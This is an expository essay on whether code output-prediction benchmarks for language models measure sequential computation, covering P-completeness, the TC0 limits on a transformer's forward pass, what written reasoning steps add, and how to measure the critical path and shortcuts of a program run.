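# Do Code Output-Prediction Benchmarks Test Sequential Computation?

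## Predicting a program's output, and what makes a computation sequential

In an output-prediction task, a language model gets a program and an input and must predict what the program returns without running it. The following short Python function is an example.

```python
def f(x, k):
    for i in range(k):
        x = (x * x + 1) % 101
    return x
```

The `%` sign takes the remainder after division, so `x` stays between 0 and 100. In `f(3, 5)`, `x` starts at 3, and the five passes through the loop change it to 10, 0 (because 10 × 10 + 1 is 101), 1, 2 and 5, so the function returns 5. The list of intermediate values is the trace of the run, and its length here is five loop iterations.

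A Python interpreter answers this instantly, but people ask language models to test whether they can work out what code does by reading it. Models now write and review a great deal of code, and they need this ability to check code without running it. Output prediction isolates the ability, and a computer can grade the replies. An output-prediction benchmark is a collection of such programs and inputs.

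Each pass through the loop in `f` needs the value from the pass before. A function that adds up the squares of a thousand numbers loops a thousand times, but a thousand people could each square one number at the same time, add the results in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and finish after ten rounds of adding. The function has a long trace but a small sequential depth, which is the smallest number of successive rounds needed to reach the answer when any amount of work can go on in parallel within a round. If the work in `f` can't be rearranged this way, then a model that reliably predicts its output for large `k` has carried out a long chain of dependent steps, and that would be worth measuring. Complexity theory makes this distinction precise and has produced theorems about which kind of computation a language model can perform.

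### Polynomial time, parallel time and P-completeness

In complexity theory, a problem is a yes/no question about inputs of any length n. This restriction matters little, because we can ask for a program's output one bit at a time. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that choosing one answer out of 2^n is the same as answering n yes/no questions. A problem belongs to the class P (polynomial time) if some algorithm answers every input of length n within about n^k steps, for some fixed k. Steps are counted on a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time.

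The usual model for measuring parallel time is the Boolean circuit, a loop-free network of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. All gates whose inputs are ready can work at the same time, so depth measures the number of parallel rounds and size measures the total work. Problems that parallelise well make up the class NC. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines NC as the problems that circuits can solve with polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth, meaning at most a fixed power of log n for inputs of length n.

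The definition of sequential depth comes with two provisos. First, "any amount of work" means any polynomial amount in the theorems. Without that size limit, a circuit could compute any function in a handful of rounds by holding a separate gate for each of the 2^n possible inputs. Second, each circuit handles only one input length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, and a single simple algorithm should be able to construct them all. Theorists call such a family uniform. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of what goes wrong without uniformity. Suppose all Turing machines are numbered, and the circuit for inputs of length N outputs whether machine N ever halts. Each circuit is trivial because it holds one fixed bit, but no algorithm could find all the right bits.

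A reduction from problem A to problem B is an easily computed translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. "Easily computed" usually means using only a logarithmic amount of memory, which is enough for a few counters and pointers into the input. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every problem in P reduces to it. These reductions can themselves be computed quickly in parallel, so a fast parallel algorithm for one P-complete problem would give one for every problem in P. Most complexity theorists think this is impossible, meaning that NC is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it. P-completeness is therefore strong evidence that a problem is sequential only to the extent that one believes this conjecture.

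### The circuit value problem

The standard P-complete problem is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a given circuit for given input values. Here is an instance with five gates, written as a Python function, with inputs `x1 = True`, `x2 = False` and `x3 = True`.

```python
def c(x1, x2, x3):
    g1 = x1 and x2     # False   round 1
    g2 = not x3        # False   round 1
    g3 = g1 or g2      # False   round 2
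    g4 = not g3        # True    round 3
    g5 = g4 and x1     # True    round 4
    return g5
```

The output is `True`. The circuit has size 5 but depth 4, because the first two gates depend only on the inputs and can share a round. A little algebra reduces the function to "`x1` and `x3` and not `x2`", which takes only two rounds. The longest chain of dependent steps in a computation, its critical path, therefore gives only an upper bound on the sequential depth. The circuit value problem is P-complete, so if NC is smaller than P, no efficient parallel method evaluates every circuit in few rounds, even though some circuits simplify easily.

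Every problem in P reduces to this one because a circuit can reproduce a Turing machine's computation. If a machine runs for t steps, we can write the contents of its tape after each step as a row below the previous one. The contents of each cell depend only on that cell and its two neighbours in the row above, including whether the machine's head is there. Replacing each of these dependencies with the same fixed cluster of gates gives a circuit whose output is the machine's answer. The grid has about t² cells, but Li and colleagues cite a 1979 construction by Pippenger and Fischer that needs only about t log t gates.

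The problem remains P-complete even when the gates are ordered so that each uses only earlier results, every gate is AND or NOT, and no gate's output feeds more than two others (Concha-Vega, 2025). Researchers usually prove that a new problem is P-complete by showing how to build circuits inside it. Concha-Vega does this for a question about graphs, where the presence or absence of an edge stands for true or false and a short fixed sequence of graph operations does the job of each gate.

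The reduction to programs needs almost no construction, because the function `c` above already is the circuit, with one gate per line. Copying any circuit's gates in order produces such a program, so predicting the output of general programs is at least as hard as the circuit value problem.

### Running a program for t steps

Output prediction is P-complete only if it is also in P, which depends on how the question specifies the running time. Suppose the input consists of a program, its data and a row of t tally marks, and the question is whether the program returns "true" within t steps. Tally marks are unary notation, so the number 7 takes seven characters. Simulating the run takes t steps, and the input is at least t characters long, so the simulation runs in time polynomial in the input's length.

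This assumes that each step takes little computation. Python's integers have no fixed size, so repeating `x = x * x` forty times, starting from 2, produces a number about a trillion bits long. The formal version avoids this problem by counting every bit operation or by limiting the size of the numbers, as the remainder does in `f`.

Hardness follows from the function `c`, but it can also be shown directly. Any problem in P has some machine M that solves it within n^k steps. The reduction maps an input of length n to M, the input, and n^k tally marks. M is the same for every input, and writing the marks takes only a counter, so the reduction is valid. Simulation with a unary time limit is therefore P-complete. The program can also be short. Liu and colleagues use the example of Rule 110, a row of cells in which a table of eight entries determines each cell's next value from its current value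 and those of its two neighbours. A few lines of Python implement it, and given a suitable starting row it can imitate any computer.

Programmers usually write loop bounds in decimal rather than in tally marks. The expression `range(10**9)` is twelve characters long and stands for a billion iterations. A bound with d digits can be nearly 10^d, so the number of steps can be exponential in the length of the program text, and step-by-step simulation no longer takes polynomial time.

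No general method can solve simulation with a decimal time limit in polynomial time. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a machine can solve within 2^(n^k) steps. Written in binary or decimal, that limit has only about n^k digits, so the reduction from the tally-mark case still works with the short notation in place of the marks, and every problem in EXPTIME reduces to simulation with a decimal time limit. The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 and *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) restates, shows that machines with sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems. EXPTIME is therefore larger than P, which it could not be if the decimal version had a polynomial-time algorithm. This result is proved, unlike the claim that P-complete problems resist parallelisation.

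That fact is about programs in general, whose memory can grow as they run. In the function `f`, however, the variable `x` can take only 101 values, so the sequence must eventually repeat. The value is 97 after iteration 12 and again after iteration 21, and from there the same nine values repeat forever. A billion is 12 plus a multiple of 9 plus 7, so `f(3, 10**9)` equals the value after iteration 19, which is 34. Finding the result of a billion iterations therefore takes only 21 iterations and a division. A shortcut is a way to get the right answer that, like this one, skips most of the trace. An item with a huge decimal bound is only practical as a test question if it has a shortcut or if somebody is willing to wait for the interpreter.

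### What one forward pass can compute

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process all the positions of a text in parallel. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A single run through the network's layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token. A model that answers directly, without first writing out intermediate steps, has one forward pass to produce the first token of its reply.

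The relevant complexity class is TC0. It contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits of constant depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs true when more than half of its inputs are true. Each gate can take any number of inputs. Constant depth means the number of layers of gates is the same for ten inputs as for ten million.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers with limited precision can solve only problems in uniform TC0. The idea follows the architecture. A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Within a layer, an attention step forms weighted averages of vectors from across the text, and a small feedforward network then transforms the result at each position. If every number has only about log n bits, then the feedforward network at one position has only polynomially many possible inputs,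 and a look-up table of constant depth can replace it. The averaging is harder, because it involves adding up n numbers at once. As Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, this is the point at which the proof needs threshold gates such as majority. A fixed number of layers, each of constant depth, still has constant depth in total. (Merrill and Sabharwal's full proof has to do more, since it must also show that a simple algorithm can construct the circuits.)

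So if TC0 is smaller than P, no transformer of this kind can solve a P-complete problem perfectly for all input lengths in one forward pass, whatever its weights. This covers the circuit value problem and output prediction with a unary time limit. The assumptions deserve spelling out:

- The number of layers stays fixed while the input length n grows.
- All intermediate values have O(log n) bits, and the subnetworks are computable in O(log n) memory. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, which is stricter for very long inputs but may be generous for short ones.
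- The model does not condition on its own earlier output.
- The conclusion concerns exact solutions for sufficiently large n. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves note that a transformer may solve small instances of these problems easily.

Earlier proofs of the TC0 bound assumed that many numbers are added exactly and rounded once at the end. Real hardware rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Li and colleagues recovered the TC0 bound with step-by-step rounding for fixed-point numbers, but left the floating-point case with logarithmic precision open. For constant precision they proved a tighter limit, AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. AC0 circuits cannot compute whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the TC0 upper bound to precision far beyond what is practical.

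Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, studied transformers that receive a polynomial number of blank tokens after the input. The model can compute something at each blank token in parallel, so the tokens add width but no sequential rounds. With averaging attention and a fixed number of layers, these models solve exactly the problems in TC0, so padding does not take them past that class. Svete and colleagues found that once a padded model can tell its positions apart, what it can compute depends on numerical precision and depth, but not on the type of attention or the width of the vectors. Such a model gets past TC0 by repeating a block of layers more times as the input grows.

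### What written steps add

The third assumption in the list above fails when a model writes intermediate results and then uses them. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so a value that took the full depth of the network to compute is available at the first layer. After T written steps, a chain of dependent operations can be about T times as long as one pass allows.

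Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much computational power a transformer gains by writing intermediate steps. A transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t steps. A Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes t steps on an input of length n in time about t² + n², up to logarithmic factors. Together, these bounds imply that transformers allowed to write any polynomial number of steps in n solve exactly the problems in P.

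In the construction, each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer never stores the tape. To find out which symbol the machine reads next, it adds up all the past moves to get the current tape position, finds the most recent step at which the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol written at that step. The proof that transformers can do this makes three idealisations beyond logarithmic precision. First, attention is "saturated", so it spreads evenly over the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. Second, each position attends only to earlier positions, not to itself. Third, the normalisation step inside each layer can act on a chosen part of the vector instead of all of it. The upper bound holds with or without these idealisations.

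Li and colleagues reached a similar result using circuits. With T written steps, a transformer can evaluate any circuit of size T, one gate per step. For the five-gate example above, it would write false, false, false, true, true. Their model needs only constant precision, with vectors whose length grows as log n. However, the theorem is non-uniform, meaning that it allows a different transformer for each input length, and the circuit's description is stored in the model's position encodings instead of in the prompt. With polynomially many steps, such transformers can solve every problem in P and the non-uniform problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve.

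The problems a transformer can solve depend on how many steps it is allowed. In Li and colleagues' fixed-point model, a logarithmic number of steps adds nothing beyond TC0, because there are only polynomially many possible strings of that length, and a constant-depth circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. A linear number is enough to run any finite-state machine over the input, which a single pass cannot do in general if the usual conjectures hold. Le and colleagues proved that adding steps beyond that level continues to help. For any reasonable r(n) of at least n and any ε > 0, transformers can solve problems in r(n)^(1+ε) steps that they cannot solve in r(n) steps.

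A polynomial number of written steps is enough in principle to predict a program's output when the time limit is written in unary, but not when it is written in decimal, because polynomially many steps can solve only problems in P and the decimal problem lies outside P. All these theorems concern whether suitable weights exist. They do not establish whether training finds those weights, or what the results imply for a finite list of test programs.

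### Whether TC0 is smaller than P

The contrast between direct answers and written steps depends on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than P. This is weaker than the conjecture that NC is smaller than P, since TC0 lies inside NC, but it is also unproven. Kolaitis and Sengupta listed it as open in August 2026, along with whether TC0 differs even from the class of problems solvable in logarithmic memory, which lies between TC0 and P.

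That would normally settle the matter for a few years, but AI systems resolved several old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, so we should check whether this was one of them. On 24 November, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved VP ≠ VNP, which means that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent of a matrix, a relative of the determinant. This result concerns the size of algebraic circuits for a problem thought to lie far beyond P, and it does not separate TC0 from P. A day later, Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) described OpenAI's proofs that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 and of a matching pair of bounds for the Fourier transform. These are all polynomial bounds on the number of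 operations. Constant-depth threshold circuits can already multiply two matrices of whole numbers, so even a sharp count of the operations does not answer the question of depth.

OpenAI's matrix multiplication paper also contains a lower bound for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether a list has a repeated entry. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 5 December 2026) re-ran the computer-checked proof and connected it to ordinary Boolean circuits. The bound does not show that element distinctness requires sequential computation, though a circuit lower bound for a problem in P seems closer to the kind of result that would. The bound is only super-linear, while TC0 allows circuits of any polynomial size, and a constant-depth circuit can solve element distinctness by comparing all pairs at once.

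The conjecture that TC0 ≠ P therefore remains unproven in early December 2026, as it was in August. A proof of P ≠ NP, which Aaronson now expects before long, would not settle it either, because that proof would separate P from a larger class, and TC0 is a smaller one. Wide agreement among experts is somewhat weaker evidence than it was a year ago, because in autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the long-standing assumption that the satisfiability problem for logical formulas takes exponential time. If TC0 equaled P, the theorem that places a forward pass inside TC0 would still be true, but it would no longer rule out a direct answer to any problem in P.

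## What worst-case hardness says about a finite set of test programs

Predicting what a program returns within a time limit written in unary is P-complete. This is a property of the whole problem, which includes infinitely many programs with no limit on their length, whereas a benchmark contains perhaps a thousand programs, most of them short. Concluding that any output-prediction benchmark tests sequential computation therefore requires several further assumptions, none of which P-completeness supports.

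### Any finite list has a lookup table

Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 items, each 500 characters long including the program and its input, or 4,000 bits at 8 bits per character. We can build a circuit with one AND gate for each item, which outputs true only if all 4,000 bits match that item. For each bit of the answer, an OR gate then combines the AND gates of the items whose answers have a 1 in that place. If answers have at most 20 characters, the circuit needs 4,000 NOT gates (to check for zeros), 1,000 AND gates and 160 OR gates, in three layers. It answers every item correctly without running any of the programs.

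This works for any finite list, however deep its programs are. Even a simulation of a billion steps with no shortcut takes up one row of the table. Every finite benchmark therefore lies in TC0, and the theorem that confines a forward pass to TC0 doesn't rule out a perfect score on any of them. Liu and colleagues accordingly state their claim for growing inputs. They say that a transformer with fixed parameters and a constant number of passes cannot solve an inherently serial *family* of problems. A particular transformer might have 48 or 96 layers, but someone could choose a deeper one for a particular list.

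The table covers only the questions on the list, though. A table for every possible 500-character question would need 2^4000 rows, a number with more than 1,200 digits. So a designer who writes new items after a model's training has ended need not worry that the model is looking up the answers in a literal table. A small circuit for the new items exists, but nobody could have built it into the model before the items were written.

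When the test items are fresh, the score estimates how often the model correctly answers questions from the designer's source. P-completeness gives no information about how often a shallow method succeeds on that source.

### A fixed cap on steps makes the family shallow

Suppose a designer admits only programs that finish within 1,000 steps but allows programs and inputs of any length. There are infinitely many of these, so a finite table no longer covers them, but the family is still shallow.

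In one step, an interpreter finds the current line, fetches the values of a few variables, performs an operation, stores the result and works out which line comes next. A circuit can find the line by comparing the current line number with every line of the program at once, and it can fetch the variables in the same way. With majority gates, it can add or multiply two numbers in a constant number of layers. If one step takes ten layers, 1,000 steps take 10,000 layers, however long the program is. The depth is constant, so the capped family is in TC0.

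The problem becomes hard again only if the cap on steps grows fast enough with the item's length, n. A cap proportional to log n isn't enough, because the circuit then has depth proportional to log n and the problem stays in NC. A cap of the square root of n is enough. If a program of m characters runs for m^k steps, adding comment lines can make it m^(2k) characters long without changing its answer. Its running time is then the square root of its length.

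With the cap, the theorem no longer applies, but the task may be just as difficult for real models. A constant depth of 10,000 layers doesn't help a model with 96. The difficulty depends on how many dependent steps the benchmark's items need and how many of them a given model can fit into one pass, and the asymptotic theorems don't determine either number. The five iterations of `f(3, 5)` might well fit into one pass, and a thousand iterations of the same loop might not, but this is a guess about particular networks.

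### Hard instances can be rare

P-completeness implies that some instances are hard (if the conjecture behind it holds), but it doesn't imply that a sample will contain any. For example, Python rejects almost every string of 500 random characters with a syntax error, so a method that always answers "syntax error" is nearly always right on programs drawn this way. The problem is still P-complete because the possible inputs still include the programs that encode circuits.

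The same thing happens with less contrived instances of the circuit value problem. *On the Depth of Randomly Generated Circuits* (Tsukiji and Xhafa, 1997) studies circuits that start with a constant number of inputs and grow one gate at a time. Each new gate draws its f inputs uniformly at random from the inputs and gates already in the circuit. The paper proves that as the number of gates n grows, the depth divided by ln n converges in probability to e × f, where e ≈ 2.718.

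For 10,000 gates with two inputs each, ln n is 9.21, and 2.718 × 2 × 9.21 is about 50. A parallel machine could evaluate such a circuit in about 50 rounds by computing all the gates of one level together, on average 200 at a time. Increasing the number of gates to a million adds only another 25 rounds. Yet even the 10,000-gate circuit, written as a Python function with one gate per line, would be 10,000 lines long and would look like a hard test of sequential execution.

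The depth grows logarithmically because wires reach far back in the list of gates. If you start at the last gate and repeatedly follow a random input wire back, each step multiplies your position in the list by a random fraction, typically dividing it by e. A typical route therefore reaches the inputs after about ln n steps, or 9 for this circuit. The depth is the length of the longest route, and there are so many routes that the longest takes 50 steps, but this length still grows logarithmically.

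A limit theorem may not be accurate at 10,000 gates, so this case needs a separate check. *On the Expected Depth of Random Circuits* (Arya, Golin and Mehlhorn, 1998) proves a bound that holds at every size, by estimating the number of gates at each depth. If H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, the probability that the depth reaches d is at most (f × H)^d / d!. For this circuit, f × H is about 19.6, so the probability that the depth reaches 51 is below one half, and the probability that it reaches 55 is below 1%.

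Even 50 overstates the work if only the last gate's value is needed. On average, only about 200 of the 10,000 gates feed into it, directly or through other gates. Some of those don't matter either, because an AND gate with one false input outputs false regardless of the other input.

Tsukiji and Xhafa conclude that the monotone circuit value problem, in which all gates are AND or OR, is in "average NC". This means that a parallel algorithm with polynomially many processors solves it in polylogarithmic expected time on circuits drawn in this way. Yet the problem is P-complete, so its worst case is as hard to parallelise as any problem in P, even if every wire runs between adjacent levels (a known result restated in Concha-Vega, 2026, *Local Homophily on Bicolored Graphs is P-complete*).

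The result depends on how one samples the circuits. *Longest path distance in random circuits* (2011) treats a more general model in which gate number x takes its inputs from positions x × X, rounded down, where X is a random fraction with any chosen distribution. Changing the distribution of X can make the chains much longer. If X always falls between 0.90 and 0.95, each step back shortens the remaining distance by at least 5%, so the longest possible path still grows only logarithmically with the number of gates and is about 180 for 10,000 gates. For the depth to grow in proportion to n, gates must take inputs from a fixed number of places back rather than a fixed fraction of the way. In the extreme case, every gate uses the one just before it, and the circuit has depth n.

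Benchmark programs aren't random circuits. A loop that updates a variable on every pass has exactly the short-range dependence that produces long chains, and people write such loops all the time. So the theorem about random circuits doesn't show that benchmark items are shallow. It shows that P-completeness is no reason to think they are deep. (Nor does it bring random circuits of every size within reach of a forward pass, since a depth that grows like ln n is still not constant.)

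### The case that serial problems are common

Liu and colleagues are more willing to draw practical conclusions from the theory. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis holds that progress on many important tasks requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside NC (they use circuits with majority gates, which gives the same class). Their rule of thumb is that a problem is likely to be inherently serial if it's obvious how to lay it out as a chain of quick steps, each depending on earlier ones, as in the circuit value problem. A program more or less specifies such a chain, so by this rule output-prediction benchmarks should contain many serial items.

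They support this partly with theorems. They cite the cellular automaton Rule 110 and Fredkin and Toffoli's billiard-ball computer, in which balls bouncing off walls and each other can simulate any Turing machine. Predicting where colliding particles end up is therefore serial in general. They also construct decision problems in which following even an approximately optimal policy is inherently serial. The long catalogue of P-complete problems also keeps growing. Concha-Vega added a model of opinion formation in which each person in turn adopts the majority view among their contacts. Contacts who agree with each other then become connected, and those who disagree become disconnected. Deciding whether two given people end up connected is P-complete.

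The other support is experimental and bears more directly on typical instances. Liu and colleagues cite work by Aggarwal and Welleck in which longer chains of reasoning beat majority voting over many answers on four mathematics benchmarks, with the same total number of tokens. They also cite an experiment in which a neural network with 8 narrow layers controlled a simulated humanoid better than one with 4 layers that were 16 times as wide. These results show that depth helps on ordinary tasks, which no worst-case theorem could establish. They are weaker evidence that the tasks have large sequential depth. A long chain of reasoning also lets a model check its work or try a second approach after the first fails, and it could try several approaches in parallel. The humanoid result compares only 8 layers with 4, so it is little evidence about chains of hundreds of steps.

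### Where the rule of thumb misleads

My main worry about the rule is that it looks at the translation in the wrong direction.

Every problem in P can be turned into circuit evaluation, so even the easy ones have a step-by-step graph. For example, one can decide whether a list of n bits contains an odd number of ones by reading the bits in order and flipping a running result whenever a bit is 1. But one can also combine the bits in pairs, like the squares in the earlier sum, and finish in about log n rounds. To prove a problem hard, one has to show the reverse reduction, that evaluating an arbitrary circuit can be turned into that problem.

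The same worry applies to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that Liu and colleagues use as an example. Solving one means working through a graph of arithmetic operations, which resembles the P-complete arithmetic version of the circuit value problem. But GSM8K's problems take only about two to eight steps, and the P-completeness of a problem with no limit on steps doesn't carry over to a family with a small fixed limit.

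The rule works best for cellular automata, but even there it is unreliable. In *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction*, Formenti, Goles and colleagues (2026) studied grids of zeros and ones that update in alternating horizontal and vertical rounds. A one never changes, and whether a zero becomes a one depends only on how many of its two neighbours in the current direction are ones, so there are eight possible update rules. The question is whether a given cell will ever change, and the obvious way to find out is to run the automaton.

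For six of the eight rules, no such simulation is necessary, because constant-depth circuits without majority gates can compute the answer. Two are trivial (nothing ever changes, or everything changes at once), but the other four look like real processes. Under one, a zero becomes a one if at least one neighbour is a one. Ones then spread until they fill the grid, so it's enough to check whether the grid contained a one at the start. Under another, a zero changes only if both neighbours are zeros, and the grid settles after two rounds.

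One of the remaining two rules is a majority rule whose prediction problem is solvable in NL, a class inside NC. The complexity of the other is unknown. When Formenti and colleagues slightly widened the majority rule's neighbourhood, prediction became P-complete. The step-by-step graph is equally evident for all these automata, so we can't distinguish the shallow ones from the hard one by the graph alone.

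A problem may also have a fast parallel algorithm that no one has found yet. In bipartite matching, the members of two groups must be paired up from a list of acceptable pairs. The textbook algorithm improves a partial matching in steps, each starting from the previous result. Fast parallel algorithms that use random bits have existed since the 1980s, but whether a fast parallel algorithm could work without randomness remained open until June 2026, when five researchers placed the problem in NC, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*.

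Even where a P-completeness proof exists, the hard instances can be very contrived. To copy a single true/false value, Concha-Vega builds a device from eleven labelled people and a cluster of tightly connected groups. The number of groups must exceed 16 for every AND gate plus 15 for every OR gate in the whole circuit, and the updates must follow a prescribed order. A social network not designed for the purpose is unlikely to contain many such devices. Programs are a better case for the hypothesis, because a deep circuit can be written as one gate per line without contrivance. But a particular test program may not encode a deep circuit.

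Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments concern the worst case, that a parallel algorithm may cover most instances that occur in practice, and that an approximate parallel solution may be good enough. They also call for experiments that vary the ratio of serial to parallel computation on real tasks. How often deep instances occur is still in dispute, and that is an empirical question. The rule of thumb is a sensible way to find candidates for a serial test, but someone still has to check them. Liu and colleagues also advise that benchmarks put inherently serial problems in a separate category, but a category defined by problem type could consist entirely of shallow instances.

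### What worst-case hardness does license

If TC0 is smaller than P, no single method of constant depth predicts the output of every program. If NC is smaller than P, the same holds for every efficient method of polylogarithmic depth. Both conditions are unproven, so results that depend on them could lose their basis, as many lower bounds did when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives examples, including a bound on the time needed to find large cliques in a graph.

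If the first conjecture is true, any fixed transformer that satisfies the assumptions of the TC0 theorem and answers directly must get infinitely many programs wrong. If it got only finitely many wrong, a lookup table could correct them all, and the transformer and table together would solve a P-complete problem in constant depth, which the conjecture rules out. The transformer therefore makes mistakes on arbitrarily long programs, and adding layers can't prevent this unless the number of layers grows with the input.

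A model can still score very well under these conditions, because the theorem only rules out being right on all programs, and a benchmark measures the percentage a model gets right on some of them. A method that handles every shallow program and guesses on the rest could get 99% on a benchmark where one program in a hundred is deep. The theorem doesn't give the program length at which a particular model starts making mistakes, or the share of programs of that length it gets wrong.

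## Measuring how much of one program run is sequential

Finding out whether a benchmark contains deep instances requires examining its programs one at a time. A fixed program on a single fixed input has a sequential depth of zero, because a circuit can output the right answer directly, like one row of the lookup table described earlier. Depth is therefore only meaningful for a method that works on many inputs. The natural choice is to fix the program and consider all inputs of the same size, such as all strings of 1,002 characters. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define the depth of a neural network in a similar way, as the smallest depth of any polynomial-size circuit that computes the same function.

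It still makes sense to start from a single run, because a run shows where the long chains are.

1. Run the program and record each operation, the variables it reads and the variable it writes. This is the trace.
2. For each value that an operation reads, draw an arrow from the operation that last wrote it. The result is the dependency graph.
3. Start at the answer and follow the arrows backwards. Discard every operation that this search doesn't reach.
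4. Give each remaining operation a number, which is 1 plus the highest number among the operations it reads from (or just 1 if it reads only inputs and constants). The highest number of all is the length of the critical path.
5. Look for shortcuts, which can make the depth much smaller than the critical path.

### From the trace to the critical path

La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024), in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, give a small program on which to try this, shown here with every update written out in full. The question is the value of `a3` at the end. (The signs `&` and `|` apply AND and OR to the binary digits of two numbers.)

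```python
a0, a1, a2 = 1, 1, 1
a3, a4, a5 = -1, -1, -1
a0 = a0 - a1    # not needed
a3 = a3 - a4    # needed
a5 = a5 & a3    # needed
a3 = a3 | a5    # needed
a0 = a0 + a1    # not needed
a1 = a1 - a3    # not needed
```

Only three of the six updates affect the final value of `a3`, as the comments show. Each reads the result of the one before, so the critical path has length 3. The depth is smaller because `a3 | (a5 & a3)` equals `a3` for any values of `a3` and `a5`. The last two updates therefore leave `a3` unchanged, and the answer is `a3 - a4`, a single subtraction.

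La Malfa and colleagues call the three needed lines the "critical path" and tested models on programs where few lines are needed. In parallel computing, the term means the longest chain of needed lines in which each line depends on the one before, and this chain can be far shorter than the full set of needed lines. For example, a program that squares a thousand numbers and adds up the squares in pairs needs all its lines, but its longest chain has eleven operations.

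The procedure also works on large programs. *Profiling Java Programs for Parallelism* (Hammacher, Streit and colleagues, 2009) traced eight Java programs and compared the number of executed bytecode instructions with the length of the critical path. A text indexer executed 372,897,081 instructions with a critical path of 647,810. A Python interpreter written in Java executed about 3.5 billion, with a critical path of about 15 million. Across the eight programs, the instruction count was 96 to 576 times the length of the critical path, without any search for shortcuts. Some of this parallelism comes from how the programs were set up for benchmarking; one of them, for example, runs seven independent test suites.

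Graphs of this size don't fit in memory, so Hammacher and colleagues never build them. They read the trace from the last instruction to the first and record, for each memory address, which later instructions read it before another instruction overwrites it. This lets them number each instruction in one pass, counting from the end of the trace.

Their graph contains only data dependencies, however, and for output prediction this leaves something out. Consider a function that counts steps.

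```python
def steps(x):
    n = 0
    while x != 1:
        x = x // 2 if x % 2 == 0 else 3 * x + 1
        n += 1
    return n
```

Operations inside a loop or branch need an arrow from the test that allowed them to run, as well as their data arrows. For example, `steps(27)` returns 111, and the updates to `n` never use `x`. Data arrows alone therefore leave out `x` and show only a sum of 111 ones, even though finding the number of ones requires following `x`.

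Skipped branches also need arrows, because after `if c: x = 5`, the value of `x` depends on `c` even when `c` is false. Similarly, the value of a list element `a[j]` depends on whether any earlier write was to position `j`. Without these arrows, the measured critical path can be shorter than the true depth, in which case it isn't a valid upper bound. The counter in a loop such as `for i in range(k)` is an exception. Adding 1 to it on every pass technically forms a chain of length k, but its value on each pass is known in advance, so the arrows for these additions can be left out.

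A simple loop can be analyzed without recording the whole trace. *Automatic Throughput and Critical Path Analysis of x86 and ARM Assembly Kernels* (2019) describes a check that places two copies of the loop body back to back and looks for chains that run from the first copy into the second. If the longest such chain adds c operations per pass, then n passes produce a chain of roughly c × n operations. If there are no such chains, the passes are independent. The method was designed for assembly code and weights each arrow by the time its instruction takes, but the same idea applies to Python.

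### Shortcuts that make the depth smaller

The measured critical path depends on how the program is written and on what the dependence graph can express. *The Parallel Semantics Program Dependence Graph* (2024) measured critical paths on an imaginary machine with unlimited cores and instant communication. On some programs, a graph that captured ordering constraints more precisely exposed more parallelism than a conventional dependence graph.

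A dependency graph doesn't show whether the same result could be computed with fewer sequential steps, as an example program from Hammacher and colleagues illustrates. For each i below n, the program's first loop calls a recursive function that adds up the numbers from 0 to i, and a second loop then adds up the results. For n = 15, their tool reported that the first loop could run 23.78 times faster in parallel but the second only 4.02 times, because each pass of the second loop needs the previous total. But addition is associative, so (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c), and pairs of the second loop's terms can be added in parallel. The result can also be computed without either loop, as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1) / 6, which is 560 for n = 15.

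**Grouping the updates.** Sums, products, maxima and minima can be grouped in this way. The running totals after each pass can also be computed in few rounds, which matters when a program uses them along the way. *Parallel Prefix Sum (Scan) with CUDA*, by Harris, Sengupta and Owens, quotes Guy Blelloch's description of running totals as a computation that seems inherently sequential but has an efficient parallel algorithm. One such algorithm is in the lecture notes for San Diego State University's *CS 662 Theory of Parallel Algorithms* (1996). Each round adds to every entry the one a fixed distance to its left. That distance is one place in the first round and doubles each round. The list 3, 1, 4, 1 becomes 3, 4, 5, 5 and then 3, 4, 8, 9, which are the four running totals. A list of 1,002 numbers takes ten rounds. The same method works for any associative operation, and Sitchinava's *Parallel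 Algorithms* includes running minima and copying the first value to every position.

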